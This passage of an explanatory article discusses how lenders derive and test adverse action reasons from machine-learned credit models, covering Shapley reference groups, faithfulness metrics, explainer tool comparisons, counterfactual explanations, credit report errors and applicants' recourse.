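Sudjianto and Burakov measured the effect of this choice in October 2026, in a simulation where they knew every applicant's true risk. They generated credit records from three hidden traits: financial stress, maturity as a borrower and eagerness for new credit. The records had six groups of factors: revolving credit (such as credit cards), delinquency, file age, recent credit seeking, installment debt and public records. They used a formula to calculate each applicant's true probability of default from the record, and 8.7 percent of applicants defaulted. The formula included interactions between factors. For example, high utilization added less risk in a file less than about four years old than in an older one.

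They repeated the experiment five times, with 300,000 new records each time. In each round they trained a boosted-tree model on 100,000 of the records and set a cut-off that refused the riskiest 20 percent. They then computed reasons for 400 refused applicants, comparing each with 50 applicants who had passed within 0.3 log odds of the cut-off. The average gap was 1.48 log odds. Delinquency was the leading reason for 57 percent of the refused applicants and revolving credit for 26 percent.

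The researchers knew the true formula, so they ran the same calculation on it to check whether the model's errors had changed the reasons. The leading group was the same for 93.2 percent of applicants. Training the model with two other popular programs also made little difference. With the same applicants and references, the leading reason matched the original for 94 to 97 percent of applicants.

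Changing the references mattered much more. In the first version, the researchers drew the 50 references at random from everyone who had narrowly passed. In the second, they chose the narrow passers most similar to the refused applicant, those the model's trees most often sorted into the same final branch as the applicant. This switch changed the leading reason for 32 percent of refused applicants. The most common change, for 11 percent, was from delinquency to revolving credit.

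One refused applicant shows how this happens. She uses 53 percent of a credit limit of $30,809, has an account at least 90 days overdue, and was last late a month ago. Her oldest account is more than 24 years old. These are the contributions of each factor group to her gap in log odds:

| Factor group | Against a broad sample of narrow passers | Against the most similar narrow passers |
|---|---|---|
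| Delinquency | 1.87 | 0.61 |
| Revolving credit | −0.07 | 1.14 |
| File age | 0.40 | 0.00 |
| Credit seeking | −0.18 | 0.02 |
| Installment debt | −0.13 | −0.01 |
| Public records | −0.13 | 0.00 |
| Total gap | 1.76 | 1.75 |

Applicants in the broad sample also used 53 percent of their credit on average, so utilization hardly distinguishes her from them. Only 54 percent of them had been late on any account, and few had been as late as she was. Delinquency therefore accounts for more than the entire gap, and her strengths elsewhere offset the excess. The similar applicants had all been late, 40 percent of them by 90 days or more, but they used only 27 percent of their credit on average. Revolving credit is therefore the leading reason when she is compared with them.

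This applicant is an extreme case. Sudjianto and Burakov chose her because her reasons shifted the most among applicants whose reasons changed from delinquency to revolving credit. For that whole group, about 45 people in each round, average utilization fell only from 53 percent in the broad sample to 38 percent among the similar applicants. The 32 percent also comes from invented records with strong interactions, so the proportion among a real lender's applicants could be higher or lower.

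Both lists account for her full gap, and the Shapley formula gives no reason to choose one over the other. The argument for a reference near the cut-off does not settle the choice either, because both samples consist of people who narrowly passed. The case for using the similar applicants is that the lender approved them with late payments much like hers, so her late payments did not rule her out. Her heavier borrowing separates her from them, and she can reduce it. The broad sample, however, is closer to the official near-cut-off method for scorecards.

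Matching can also hide a weakness that the references share with the applicant. The more closely they share it, the less it can contribute to the gap between her score and theirs. If they share it exactly, it contributes nothing, even if it is the main reason she scored worse than most people who passed. A lender could keep an embarrassing factor out of its notices by choosing references who share it. For this reason, the broad sample seems the safer default, provided the lender fixes it in advance and uses it for every applicant.

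But compared with the broad sample, only two groups raised this applicant's risk, so her notice would cite delinquency and "length of credit history." The second reason would be true, but she, like almost any reader, would probably take it to mean that 24 years was too short. Her history actually raised her risk because it was too long. The formula treats a young file as less risky when utilization is high, and the oldest accounts in the broad sample averaged less than seven years.

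### What moved the score and what predicts default

File age raised this applicant's score gap by 0.40, but a lender may learn little about her from it. Sudjianto and Burakov distinguish a factor's contribution to the score from its conditional weight of evidence, which is the information it adds about default risk once the rest of the record is known. Suppose a lender estimates an applicant's chance of default at 10 percent without considering her revolving credit, and at 20 percent after considering it. The odds of default rise from 0.11 to 0.25, a factor of 2.25. Revolving credit has therefore added 0.81 units of evidence, the natural logarithm of 2.25.

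This comparison uses people who match the applicant on everything else, whether or not they passed. For the applicant in the table, delinquency adds 2.01 units and revolving credit adds 1.05, so both are bad signs whichever references the lender picks. File age moved her score relative to the broad sample, but it adds only 0.04 here, so it barely helps predict whether she will default.

The two quantities differ most clearly when inputs overlap. If two inputs record the same late payment, neither adds any information once the lender knows the other, so each has a conditional weight of zero. The model may still raise the applicant's score because of them. A lender that chose its reasons by conditional evidence would then leave out the late payment. Sudjianto and Burakov therefore say that conditional evidence is not an adverse action reason. The interpretation of Regulation B supports this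 view, because it calls for the factors the lender scored, whether or not they were good predictors.

Conditional evidence is also harder to estimate because it depends on how people repay as well as on the model, and a lender usually sees repayment only for the applicants it accepted. In the simulation, an earlier approval policy had kept out many people with heavy borrowing or late payments, so these traits were rarer among accepted customers. For refused applicants, evidence based on accepted customers differed from evidence based on all applicants by an average of 0.54 for revolving credit and 0.74 for delinquency.

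It is mainly useful to the lender's own analysts. If a factor often leads the list of reasons but adds little evidence of default, the lender may want to ask why its model relies so heavily on that factor, even if the notices are accurate.

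## How to test whether the reasons match the model

A lender that computes reasons from a learned model needs some way to check them, because Regulation B requires an accurate description of what the lender considered or scored. Researchers use the term "faithfulness", or in some papers "fidelity", for how accurately an explanation represents the model's behavior for a particular person. They have proposed many tests for it, and two reasonable tests can produce opposite results for the same notice.

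### Faithful reasons from a bad model

A reason can be faithful to a model even when the model is wrong. Suppose a lender's model wrongly treats store cards as a sign of trouble, and the lender refuses an applicant because she has three of them. Her store cards are still the faithful reason. Sudjianto and Burakov point out that the difference between two applicants' scores need not match the difference in their true risk unless the model's log odds are correct. A lender should still report the model's reasons, because the model determined the decision.

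A faithful reason also doesn't have to be a cause of default. Many recent inquiries may predict default even if asking for credit does not make anyone less able to repay. An applicant who stops applying for a year could then raise her score without becoming a safer borrower. Tests of faithfulness change a model's inputs or compare its scores for different people, so they can show how the model uses a record but not why people default.

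These tests also cover only the model's part in the decision. If a loan officer refused someone after reading the file, rescoring the application can't show whether the officer's stated reasons were the real ones.

### Three formulas

Shanklin and colleagues compare three well-known tests. In each, *s(x)* is the model's score for the refused applicant's record *x*, and a higher score means stronger support for the refusal. For a credit model, the score could be the log odds of default.

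Infidelity tests the numbers that an attribution method gives to the inputs. The tester makes a change *I* to the record, uses the numbers (written φ) to predict how far the score will fall, and compares this with the actual fall:

$$\text{infidelity} = \text{average over } I \text{ of } \Big(\phi \cdot I - \big[s(x) - s(x - I)\big]\Big)^2$$

A result of zero means that every prediction was right. The tester has to decide which changes to try.

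The other two tests ignore the numbers and look only at *R*, the set of factors that the explanation names. This suits a credit notice, which lists factors without amounts. For sufficiency, the tester keeps the named factors as they are, neutralizes everything else, and checks how much of the score is lost:

$$\text{sufficiency} = s(x) - s(x^{R})$$

A low value is good, because it means the named factors nearly account for the score by themselves. For comprehensiveness, the tester neutralizes the named factors and keeps everything else:

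$$\text{comprehensiveness} = s(x) - s(x^{\setminus R})$$

Here a high value is good, because it means the score depended heavily on the named factors.

DeYoung and colleagues introduced sufficiency and comprehensiveness in 2020 for text models, where a tester can delete words from the input. A credit model can't score a record with no utilization figure, so the tester has to substitute a value from a reference applicant. The test result therefore depends on the choice of reference applicant, as the reasons do.

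### Opposite verdicts on the same notice

In the invented model from Shanklin and colleagues described in the previous section, a short credit history and high utilization together add 4 to the log odds, but neither adds anything alone. Delinquency adds 3 and inquiries add 2.5, each independently. An applicant with all four problems has log odds 9.5 higher than a reference applicant with none. Her Shapley values are 2 for history, 2 for utilization, 3 for delinquency and 2.5 for inquiries, so a notice with two reasons names delinquency and inquiries.

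A notice that names utilization and delinquency scores better on comprehensiveness than that notice. Correcting her utilization removes the whole joint effect of 4, and correcting her delinquency removes another 3, so the log odds fall by 7. Correcting delinquency and inquiries lowers them by only 5.5.

The Shapley notice does better on sufficiency. Someone with only delinquency and inquiries would have log odds of 5.5, 4 short of the applicant's 9.5. Someone with only high utilization and delinquency would have log odds of 3, 6.5 short, because high utilization adds nothing without a short history. The tests conflict because comprehensiveness starts from her actual record, which already contains the short history, and sufficiency starts from an almost clean one.

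Infidelity can favor yet another notice. If the tester corrects one problem at a time, the log odds fall by 4, 4, 3 and 2.5. The Shapley values are wrong by 2 for both history and utilization, so the infidelity, which is the average squared error, is (4 + 4 + 0 + 0) / 4 = 2. A method that reported 4, 4, 3 and 2.5 would have an infidelity of zero, and its two leading reasons would be history and utilization. But if the tester corrects all four problems at once, the log odds fall by 9.5, which is the sum of the Shapley values, while the other method's numbers add up to 13.5.

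Shanklin and colleagues set this example against the opposite case, in which a penalty applies if either of two factors is adverse. Suppose that the same applicant gets 4 for having a short history or high utilization, and no more for having both. Correcting one of them now achieves nothing. These are the results for three possible notices under each version of the model:

| Factors named | Comprehensiveness, only together | Sufficiency, only together | Comprehensiveness, either one | Sufficiency, either one |
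|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delinquency, inquiries | 5.5 | 4.0 | 5.5 | 4.0 |
| Utilization, delinquency | 7.0 | 6.5 | 3.0 | 2.5 |
| History, utilization | 4.0 | 5.5 | 4.0 | 5.5 |

The "either one" penalty reverses the results for the first two notices. The notice naming delinquency and inquiries now does better on comprehensiveness, and the one naming utilization and delinquency does better on sufficiency.

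Her Shapley values are the same under both models, so she would get the same letter. But paying down her cards would lower her log odds by 4 under one model and leave them unchanged under the other. Ranking factors by the effect of correcting each one alone would distinguish the two models but miss the penalty in the second. Shanklin and colleagues conclude that the aim of helping applicants counts against the Shapley ranking in some cases but does not provide a rule to replace it.

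### Why the tests disagree

Shanklin and colleagues argue that faithfulness is an incompletely specified requirement. A faithful explanation must be accurate, but only a definite claim can be checked for accuracy, and a list of reasons can be read as more than one claim. "High utilization, delinquency" could mean that the refusal depended on these two problems, which comprehensiveness tests, or that they would have been enough for a refusal, which sufficiency tests.

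They also consider whether the disagreement comes from rival ideas of what faithfulness is, like the rival ideas researchers have of fairness, or from measurement error. All eight tests that Shanklin and colleagues analyze use the same standard, which is how the model scores the actual record and altered versions of it, so rival ideas of faithfulness don't explain the disagreement. Measurement error doesn't explain it either, because the figures in the table are exact and still conflict.

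If this is right, no single metric is correct for every use. A tester must justify three choices for the use at hand: which altered records to compare, what result counts in the explanation's favor, and how to combine the results. For credit notices, Shanklin and colleagues think the law and its purposes support comparisons near the cut-off. They don't resolve how to handle joint effects, and they leave the other two choices for later. Their argument is more convincing as a diagnosis of the problem than as advice to a lender that has to send notices now.

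The Wells Fargo procedure, which names the factors with the largest Shapley values, is provably equivalent to picking the notice that does best on a particular faithfulness test. The tester replaces the values of different sets of factors with the reference applicant's, then measures how closely the fall in the score tracks the fraction of the notice's factors in each set. With four factors, the test gives each set of one or three twice the weight of each set of two. A lender that chose its reasons by Shapley value and validated them with this test would always find that it had picked the best notice of that length, so an examiner should ask who chose the comparisons and why.

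How the test is set up does not affect every result. If a notice cites a factor the model never uses, neutralizing that factor will not change the score, whichever reference applicant is chosen. A notice that cites a strength as a weakness is also quick to detect, because correcting the supposed problem worsens the score. Faithfulness tests seem better at catching such mistakes than at choosing among several defensible lists of reasons.

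### A test on real credit records

When a complex model is used on real records, nobody has a list of the correct reasons to check against, so Blattner, Stark and colleagues (2023) used indirect tests in *Machine Learning Explainability & Fairness*. They did the study for FinRegLab, a nonprofit research organization, with two Stanford professors, and knew of no other public, independent evaluation of commercial tools for this purpose.

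The data came from a credit bureau's records on more than 600,000 people who applied for a credit card between November 2011 and May 2012. The models predicted bankruptcy or serious trouble with card debt within two years of opening a card. One was a logistic regression with few inputs. Two complex models, a set of boosted trees and a neural network, used 652 inputs.

The researchers treated anyone with a predicted default probability above 10 percent as refused. They ran nine tools on 3,000 of these people, and each tool listed four inputs as the main reasons for each refusal. Five of the tools came from companies and four were open-source. Six of the nine used SHAP, a family of programs for estimating Shapley values. Four of those six selected the inputs that had raised the applicant's predicted risk the most. The other two ranked inputs by the absolute size of their effect, so an input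 that had strongly helped the applicant could be listed as a reason for refusal. The last three tools used LIME, which fits a simple linear model near the applicant.

In one test, which is similar to sufficiency, the researchers looked for another applicant whose values on the four named inputs were as close as possible to those of the refused applicant. If those inputs explain the refusal, the model should refuse the second applicant too. In the other test, which is closer to comprehensiveness, they tried to improve the refused applicant's four inputs and checked whether the applicant would now pass. They also ran both tests on four inputs picked at random.

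| How the tool chose four inputs | Lookalikes approved, complex models | Lookalikes approved, logistic regression | Applicants who pass after changes, complex models | Applicants who pass after changes, logistic regression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP, largest increases in risk | 4% | 9% | 13% | 9% |
| LIME | 28% | 18% | 3% | 16% |
| At random | 33% | 27% | 2% | 2% |

With a good tool, the model approves few lookalikes, and many applicants pass after the changes. On the complex models, the four SHAP tools designed to find increases in risk did well, and LIME was hardly better than chance. Changing the inputs that LIME identified raised the predicted default probability by about one percentage point on average. The model approved 24 percent of lookalikes for the weaker of the two SHAP tools that ranked by absolute size.

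The tests disagreed on the logistic regression. SHAP did better with lookalikes and LIME did better when the researchers changed the inputs, so a lender that ran only one test could have picked either tool, depending on the test. Blattner and colleagues suggest that LIME may do better on this model than on complex ones because it relies on a linear approximation.

Even the best tool got only 15 percent of applicants past the complex models' cut-off. Blattner and colleagues think this is more likely because no four of the 652 inputs matter that much by themselves than because the tools missed the main reasons. A model with dozens of measures of late payment spreads the effect among them, and some applicants were also far from passing. The lookalike test is easier to pass because a person who matches the applicant on one measure of late payment probably resembles her on the rest.

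For the same reason, it cannot easily distinguish the input that mattered from a close substitute. The researchers checked this separately by changing the input most closely correlated with each one the tools named. On the complex models, changing the inputs named by the four better SHAP tools always reduced predicted risk more than changing their substitutes did. For LIME, this was true only slightly more than half the time.

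The study ranked tools against one another and chance, so the top-ranked tool could still be wrong about many applicants. It also did not test actual notices. The credit bureau had hidden the names of some inputs, so the researchers could not translate them into the phrases that applicants see.

### How often the tools agree

Blattner and colleagues also counted how many inputs two tools' lists of four had in common for the same applicant and the same model. On the complex models, pairs of tools shared 0.74 inputs on average. That is low, but well above the 0.02 or so expected from two random lists of four drawn from 652 inputs. The four better SHAP tools shared 1.79 on average, and the LIME tools shared 0.31.

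In some of these disagreements, the tools name nearly the same thing. One might name the change in all monthly balances and another the change in retail card balances. When the researchers sorted the inputs into fourteen categories, the overlap among the better SHAP tools rose to 2.25. Part of that rise is automatic, because lists match more often when there are fewer categories to choose from. Even so, two of the better tools explaining the same refusal typically differed on nearly half their reasons.

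Changing the model had a larger effect. When the same kind of tool explained the same person's refusal by the boosted trees and by the neural network, only 30 percent of the inputs it named were the same, and every other pair of models overlapped less. Two models can learn different patterns from the same data, and a faithful tool should show that difference, so low overlap isn't necessarily a fault. So an applicant refused by two lenders can't conclude from conflicting letters that either letter is wrong.

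Researchers outside credit have found similar problems. Shanklin and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Krishna and colleagues that documented disagreement among explanations, and a 2023 study by Barr and colleagues that documented disagreement among the metrics themselves. They also quote a 2025 study by Miró-Nicolau and colleagues, which found some of these metrics "not reliable enough to be used in real scenarios".

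Industry guidance has since become more specific about which methods to avoid. FinRegLab's *Framework for Managing Machine Learning Models in Consumer Credit Underwriting* (2026), which draws on banks' experience, rejects an early approach in which lenders built a second, simpler model to imitate the learned one and then explained the simpler model. *Comparative Analysis of Machine Learning Credit Risk Model Interpretability* (2021), which compared reasons taken directly from a commercial neural network with reasons from a logistic regression that stood in for it, raises the same objection. The simpler model can reproduce the scores well and still get the reasons wrong. For example, if people with high balances nearly always have high utilization, the simpler model may rely on balances where the original relied on utilization.

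FinRegLab considers some variation among the remaining methods normal, even with the best tools, because the results depend on the data sample, the comparison group and other technical settings. But *SHAP Stability in Credit Risk Management* (2025), a case study of a credit card model, calls consistency vital for notices and audits. Both views are reasonable if they concern different things. A lender should get the same reasons each time it runs its own procedure on the same record, but it can't expect another lender's procedure to produce those reasons.

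FinRegLab reports that lenders often check their methods before launch, sometimes by altering the named inputs and measuring the effect on the score, much as the 2023 study did. After launch, some check whether similar applicants get similar reasons. But the statutes and Regulation B set no metric or passing mark, so each lender decides what counts as accurate enough.

### The lender chooses the method

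A lender that can choose the explanation method can pick one that produces convenient reasons. Bordt and colleagues made this objection in their 2022 paper *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts*. A context is adversarial when the people giving and receiving an explanation have opposing interests, as a lender and a refused applicant may. Shanklin and colleagues summarize the objection as a worry that ambiguity lets the provider select explanations that are hard to contest.

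A lender could hide a reason it would rather not disclose without lying. Suppose its model marks people down for shopping at pawn shops, especially if they also have a short credit history. The lender could compare refused applicants with approved ones who shop at the same places. It could use Shapley values, which would assign half of the joint effect to credit history. It could also rank each kind of purchase separately, so that no single one reached the top four. Each choice is defensible, and the applicant sees only the four phrases that result.

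The 2023 results limit this freedom somewhat, since a lender with a complex model would have trouble defending LIME given those figures. But the four better SHAP tools still differed from one another, even though they were all explaining a fixed model. If FinRegLab is right that some variation is normal, an examiner can't treat disagreement with another tool as evidence of bad faith, which makes the objection harder to answer.

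One safeguard is to require the lender to choose and document its explanation tool, reference group and factor groups in advance, and to use them for every applicant. The lender then cannot change them from case to case to get convenient reasons, but it could still choose settings that keep an embarrassing factor off every notice. To detect that, an examiner would have to rerun the model with other reasonable settings and see which factors appear.

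Applicants and outside researchers cannot do this, and sometimes they lack even a proper description of the procedure. Shanklin and colleagues set aside several other proposals for generating notices, including a 2022 paper by Krivorotov and Richey and tools from Upstart, Fiddler, H2O.ai and Zest AI, because these proposals give less detail about their procedures than the Wells Fargo researchers did.

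### Models that need no second procedure

The main reply to Bordt and colleagues is to use a model whose reasons anyone with access to it can read directly. A scorecard is one example. A generalized additive model is more flexible, because each input gets its own curve instead of a few bands of points:

$$f(x) = g_1(x_1) + g_2(x_2) + \dots + g_K(x_K)$$

The curve for utilization could be nearly flat up to 50 percent and then climb steeply. If *gₖ* is the curve for input *k*, that input contributes *gₖ(xₖ) − gₖ(rₖ)* to the difference in log odds between applicant *x* and the reference applicant *r*. *Explaining Adverse Actions in Credit Decisions Using Shapley Decomposition*, a paper by Wells Fargo researchers, calls the problem straightforward for additive models of this kind.

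The three tests also no longer conflict. Suppose the contributions add up to a gap *G*, and those of the named factors add up to *C*. Comprehensiveness is then *C* and sufficiency is *G − C*, so the notice that does best on one also does best on the other. Infidelity is zero no matter which inputs the tester replaces with the reference applicant's values.

This holds only if the tests use the same reference. The logistic regression in the 2023 study was additive, but different tools still did better on each test, because one test compared each applicant with a similar real applicant and the other altered the applicant's own record.

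An additive model cannot represent a joint effect like the one between short history and high utilization. A compromise is to add a limited number of terms for pairs of inputs. A person can inspect each term as a grid and check whether it makes sense. The lender would again have to decide how to divide a pair's joint effect between its two inputs, but because the pair has its own visible term, the lender could instead name the pair as a single reason.

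In the invented model, "high utilization with a short credit history" would be worth 4 and come first. A notice listing that combination and delinquency would have a comprehensiveness of 7, matching the best two-factor notice, and a sufficiency of 2.5, better than any two-factor notice. It would also put three factors on two lines, and the CFPB's interpretation doesn't address whether a combination can count as one reason.

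### What readable models cost

The usual argument against readable models is that they predict less well. In the 2023 study, the complex models generally predicted better than the simple ones and also did better on measures of disparity between groups. But the simple models had far fewer inputs as well as simpler structures, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of readability. Blattner and colleagues did not evaluate models designed to be readable.

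Vendors have a stake in this question. Zest AI's *Model explainability reexplained* (2025) criticizes efforts to steer lenders toward "so-called 'interpretable' models" and maintains that both the science and the law support the company's own method of explaining complex ones. Zest AI sells that method and supports its case with its own experiment. Showing that lenders lose nothing by using readable models would also require evidence from real applicants, which simulations can't supply.

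The accuracy lost by using an additive model probably varies by lender. The loss should be small if the inputs rarely interact, and adding a few pairwise interactions may recover most of it. FinRegLab notes that some developers measure the loss directly, by building models under different constraints and comparing their accuracy. Requiring this comparison seems sensible, because a less accurate model refuses more applicants who would have repaid, and a clear letter does little to make up for a wrong refusal.

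Most lenders already combine the two approaches. According to FinRegLab, they limit the depth of trees or the number of inputs in a combined feature, and require most relationships to run in one direction. They then apply post-hoc tools to the resulting model. Some lenders limit complexity severely, while others allow much more and rely on the tools. Unlike the constraints, the tools have no effect on how well the model predicts.

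An additive model determines how to divide the score among its inputs, but not whom to compare the applicant with, which inputs to group, or how many reasons to list. Even the two official methods for choosing reasons from a scorecard can produce different notices from the same points.

They also don't reveal why the developer chose one input over another. FinRegLab gives the example of a lender with four overlapping measures of a person's highest credit limit:

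- on any bank card, including accounts where the person is only an authorized user
- on bank cards for which the person is directly liable
- on retail cards
- on any revolving account except a home equity line

A developer might keep the measures for directly liable bank cards and retail cards without knowing what distinct risk each one captures. Developers usually document the inputs they used but write little about those they left out, and they seldom evaluate more than a few alternative models thoroughly. If the lender refuses someone over a low limit on her retail cards, the notice can be perfectly faithful to the model. But a model that used one of the other measures might have predicted default equally well and led to a different reason, or to her approval.

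## From a ranked list to words a person can use

After ranking the factor groups, a lender has to put each one into words, usually a standard phrase. This step leaves out much of what the lender knows about the refusal.

Dana, an invented applicant, owes $4,500 on credit cards with combined limits of $5,000, a utilization of 90 percent. She made a late payment 14 months ago, other lenders have asked for her file five times in the past six months, and her oldest account is three years old. The lender runs the credit bureau's data through its own scorecard and refuses her because she scores 176 points, below the cut-off of 200. Compared with applicants who narrowly passed, she falls furthest short on revolving credit.

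### What a phrase leaves out

If the lender writes only "revolving credit", Dana can't tell whether she owes too much, has too low a limit or uses too much of it. If the scorecard uses only utilization, she could get down to 30 percent by repaying $3,000, or by having her limits raised to $15,000 without repaying anything. If it uses the balance, only repaying helps. Ranking the three inputs as one group avoids impossible records, but the lender then has to separate them again to give a reason as specific as "proportion of card balances to credit limits".

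Lenders don't have to explain how or why a factor counted, so even an exact phrase need not show whether the applicant's figure was too high or too low. Dana will probably guess that 90 percent is too high. She would have more trouble with "length of employment" if the lender used a learned model. *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons* (Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan, 2019) gives a hypothetical example of a model that favors people who have spent two to four years in their job and marks down those who have stayed for five or more.

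Dana also can't tell from the phrase whether she missed the cut-off by 2 points or by 100, or whether her cards account for most of the gap. In a test on loans from the peer lending platform Lending Club, *Explaining Data-Driven Decisions made by AI Systems* (2020) used SHAP to rank the inputs behind four simulated refusals. The loan amount came first in all four. Applicants whose letters began with "amount of credit requested" would not know how much less each should ask for.

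Lenders have known for years that the phrases confuse people. CNNMoney (2014) reported a survey in which almost half of lenders said unclear communication frustrated their customers, and a third said clearer language would help. Only 10 percent translated the disclosures into Spanish. VantageScore had set up a website, ReasonCode.org, where people could enter a code and read a longer explanation with advice.

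### One refusal told in three ways

A standard notice would give Dana four reasons:

- proportion of card balances to credit limits
- recent late payment
- number of recent inquiries
- length of credit history

The lender could instead give Dana a counterfactual explanation, a statement of a change to the inputs that would have changed the decision. Ideally, the change is as small as possible, according to *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (2017). Suppose she would gain 18 points for utilization of 30 percent or less, 8 for no more than two inquiries, and 10 for no late payment in the past two years. The lender could write: "You would have qualified if you had owed $1,500 or less on your cards and had no more than two inquiries in the past six months." Those changes would have brought her to 202 points.

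A third possibility is a list with sizes:

| Reason | Dana | Typical applicant who narrowly passed | Points below their average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Card balances compared with limits | 90% ($4,500 of $5,000) | 40% | 14 |
| Late payments in the past two years | 1 | 0 | 7 |
| Inquiries in the past six months | 5 | 3 | 5 |
| Age of oldest account | 3 years | 5 years | 3 |

After reading the standard notice, Dana might sensibly pay $3,000 off her cards, because the notice lists them first. She would then have 194 points, and the lender would refuse her again. The counterfactual would help her avoid that mistake. However, it leaves out the late payment, so if the bureau had recorded an on-time payment as late, she would not learn that the error had counted against her.

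Listing the size of each item lets her check every figure. If the lender adds that she was 24 points short, she can also see that no single item explains the refusal. But she would still have to guess which changes would be enough for approval, because the list shows how many points she lost against the average rather than how many she could gain.

This difference arises because counterfactuals explain a decision, while importance rankings explain a score (*Monetizing Explainable AI*, 2023). Barocas and colleagues connect this distinction to two kinds of respect for the applicant. Principal reasons justify the decision by identifying what counted most against her, while a counterfactual helps her get a different decision next time.

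### Finding mistakes in the record

Errors in credit files are fairly common, though estimates vary widely. Consumer Reports' *Credit Checkup* (2024) cites a 2012 FTC study in which 21 percent of consumers disputed errors and got at least one report changed. Five percent had errors serious enough to affect their interest rate or ability to get credit.

In Consumer Reports' project, 44 percent of the people who checked their reports found an error, and 27 percent found one about a debt. These people had answered a call to check their files, so they may have been more likely than most to suspect a problem. In Consumer Reports' nationally representative survey of 2,087 adults in October 2023, 11 percent of those who had ever checked a report had found an error. The FTC's figures are 14 years old, but they seem the most useful because they count changes that the bureaus actually made. NCLC (2026)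 still cites them.

A notice can easily leave out the error that mattered. Suppose the bureau's file on Dana still shows a car loan that she has repaid. She gets 50 points for installment debt, 3 more than the average applicant who narrowly passed, so the notice does not list it as a reason for her refusal. If the bureau removed the loan, she would get 75 points, and her total would rise to 201. But the notice lists her cards, late payment, inquiries and oldest account, so she would check those, and they are all correct.

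This happens because the ranking selects factors on which the applicant looks weak. An error that makes an excellent record look good can lower a score as much as one that makes an average record look poor, but it won't appear on the list. The way a lender divides a joint effect among factors can also keep a wrong entry off the notice, as in the utilization example from Shanklin and colleagues. Dana is entitled to a free copy of her whole report, but she would have to read every line without knowing which ones the lender scored.

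Several counterfactuals would be more useful than a single one. *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* recommends offering a varied set in many situations, and one of Dana's might begin "if you had no car loan". Dana has no car loan, so she would know at once that the file was wrong. In *The explanation dialogues* (2025), a study of what experts want from explanations under European data protection law, one participant valued counterfactuals because they let consumers check that their data had been entered correctly.

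Finding an error does not guarantee a correction. ProPublica described the case of Rebecca Sheppard, a Colorado accountant whose credit score fell by about 85 points because of her ex-husband's $240,000 student loan. She knew which entry was wrong and had a letter from the loan's account manager confirming that she did not owe the money. The three big bureaus still refused to remove the entry, and she sued them in January 2026.

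A bureau normally has 30 days to investigate a dispute. It relies heavily on an automated system, e-OSCAR, which sends the dispute to the company that supplied the data and returns that company's answer. According to ProPublica, TransUnion had 171 workers in 2021 to handle disputes covering 38 million entries, or more than 220,000 entries per worker. TransUnion says it has since added staff.

People who can't resolve a dispute with a credit bureau can complain to the CFPB. The CFPB's *Consumer Response Annual Report* (2026) counts 5.8 million complaints about credit or consumer reporting in 2025, 88 percent of all the complaints it received. Companies provided non-monetary relief, such as a correction, for 40 percent of the credit or consumer reporting complaints that the CFPB forwarded to them. The bureaus differed widely, however. ProPublica found that Experian resolved nearly 20 percent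 of complaints in the consumer's favor in 2024 and less than 1 percent in 2025. TransUnion's rate had roughly halved by October 2025. Equifax, which had agreed to a CFPB order to reform its dispute process, showed no similar fall.

Complaint numbers are a poor guide to how many files contain errors. The bureaus say that many complaints are illegitimate and come from credit repair firms, which charge people to challenge negative entries. The CFPB blamed such firms and social media influencers when it changed its complaint portal in June 2026 (Berry, 2026, *CFPB makes changes to complaint portal, citing abuse*). But of the 4.6 million complaints that the agency sent to the three big bureaus between January 2024 and June 2025, about 52 percent concerned wrong information or a poor investigation and came from people who said they had already raised the problem with the bureau, according to the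 CFPB's *Annual report of credit and consumer reporting complaints* (2025).

### The assumptions behind advice

Barocas and colleagues argue that both principal reasons and counterfactuals are useful as advice only if several easily overlooked assumptions hold.

One assumption is that a change in an input corresponds to something a person can do. "Increase your income" might mean finding a new job, asking for a raise or working longer hours, and these take different amounts of time. *Effort-Centric Fairness in Lending Decisions* (2026) makes a similar point, citing Karimi and colleagues' argument that counterfactuals show people where they need to get to but not how to get there.

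Another assumption is that the other inputs stay the same. Barocas and colleagues imagine an applicant whose lender scores income and length of employment. If he takes a better-paid job, his income rises but his length of employment drops to zero, and the lender may refuse him again. If he waits for a raise, both inputs improve, so he may need a smaller raise than the explanation suggested. Dana could make a similar mistake by taking out a loan to pay off her cards. Her utilization would fall, but she would have a new inquiry and more installment debt, and she would have no warning if her notice omitted installment debt.

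To find the smallest change that would lead to approval, the lender must also put unlike inputs on one scale, deciding, for example, how many dollars of income equal a year in a job. Lenders usually take the scale from the spread of values in their data, so one might equate a year with $5,000 and another with $10,000. Neither figure reflects how hard the change would be for a particular applicant. Reasons ranked by scorecard points seem less open to this criticism, because points measure every factor's effect on the same score, but they don't measure effort either. One applicant could repay $3,000 from savings tomorrow, while another might need two years.

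Advice can also go out of date, since lenders regularly retrain their models. Dana might spend a year following a counterfactual and then find that the lender now requires utilization below 20 percent. Wachter and colleagues proposed treating the counterfactual as a promise, so that the lender must approve anyone who makes the recommended changes. Lenders would probably resist an open-ended promise, because a recession could make the old cut-off far too lenient. A promise that expired after six or twelve months might be workable.

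These problems remain even if the lender tries harder to help. To give Dana the best advice, it would need to know about her savings, health, family and career plans. Barocas and colleagues see a paradox here, because collecting all this to respect her autonomy would also invade her privacy. The lender would also have a conflict of interest. If it can approve loans at several interest rates, it has to choose which one to advise her on, and it could choose the most profitable. Dana might follow the advice and get that loan without ever learning how she could have qualified for a cheaper one.

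### Applicants who cannot qualify

Recourse is a person's ability to obtain a better decision by changing something within their power. Some applicants have none. Cheon, Friedler and Ustun (2024), in *Feature Responsiveness Scores*, trained models on three public sets of consumer finance data. They specified which inputs a person could change and in which direction, then searched for changes that would lead to approval. They also made a list of up to four reasons for each refused applicant. These are the results for their boosted-tree models, with reasons chosen by SHAP:

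| Data | No change leads to approval | One change is enough | Two or more changes needed | No single change to a listed input is enough |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Home equity credit (5,842 people) | 53.1% | 25.3% | 21.6% | 82.3% |
| German credit (1,000 people) | 11.8% | 68.2% | 20.0% | 99.1% |
| Give Me Some Credit (120,268 people) | 11.5% | 76.0% | 12.5% | 43.3% |

The poor results in the last column reflect two problems. In the home equity data, about three-quarters of refused applicants could not have passed by changing any single input, so no list could have shown them one change that would work. For about 70 percent of the rest, the SHAP list included a suitable input. That share was about 75 percent in the largest data set but 1 percent in the German one, where people could change only 9 of the 36 inputs.

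The test would also count lists like Dana's as failures, because none of her four reasons would be enough by itself, even though correcting two of them would get her approved. The researchers trained these models themselves, so the proportions at a real lender could be quite different.

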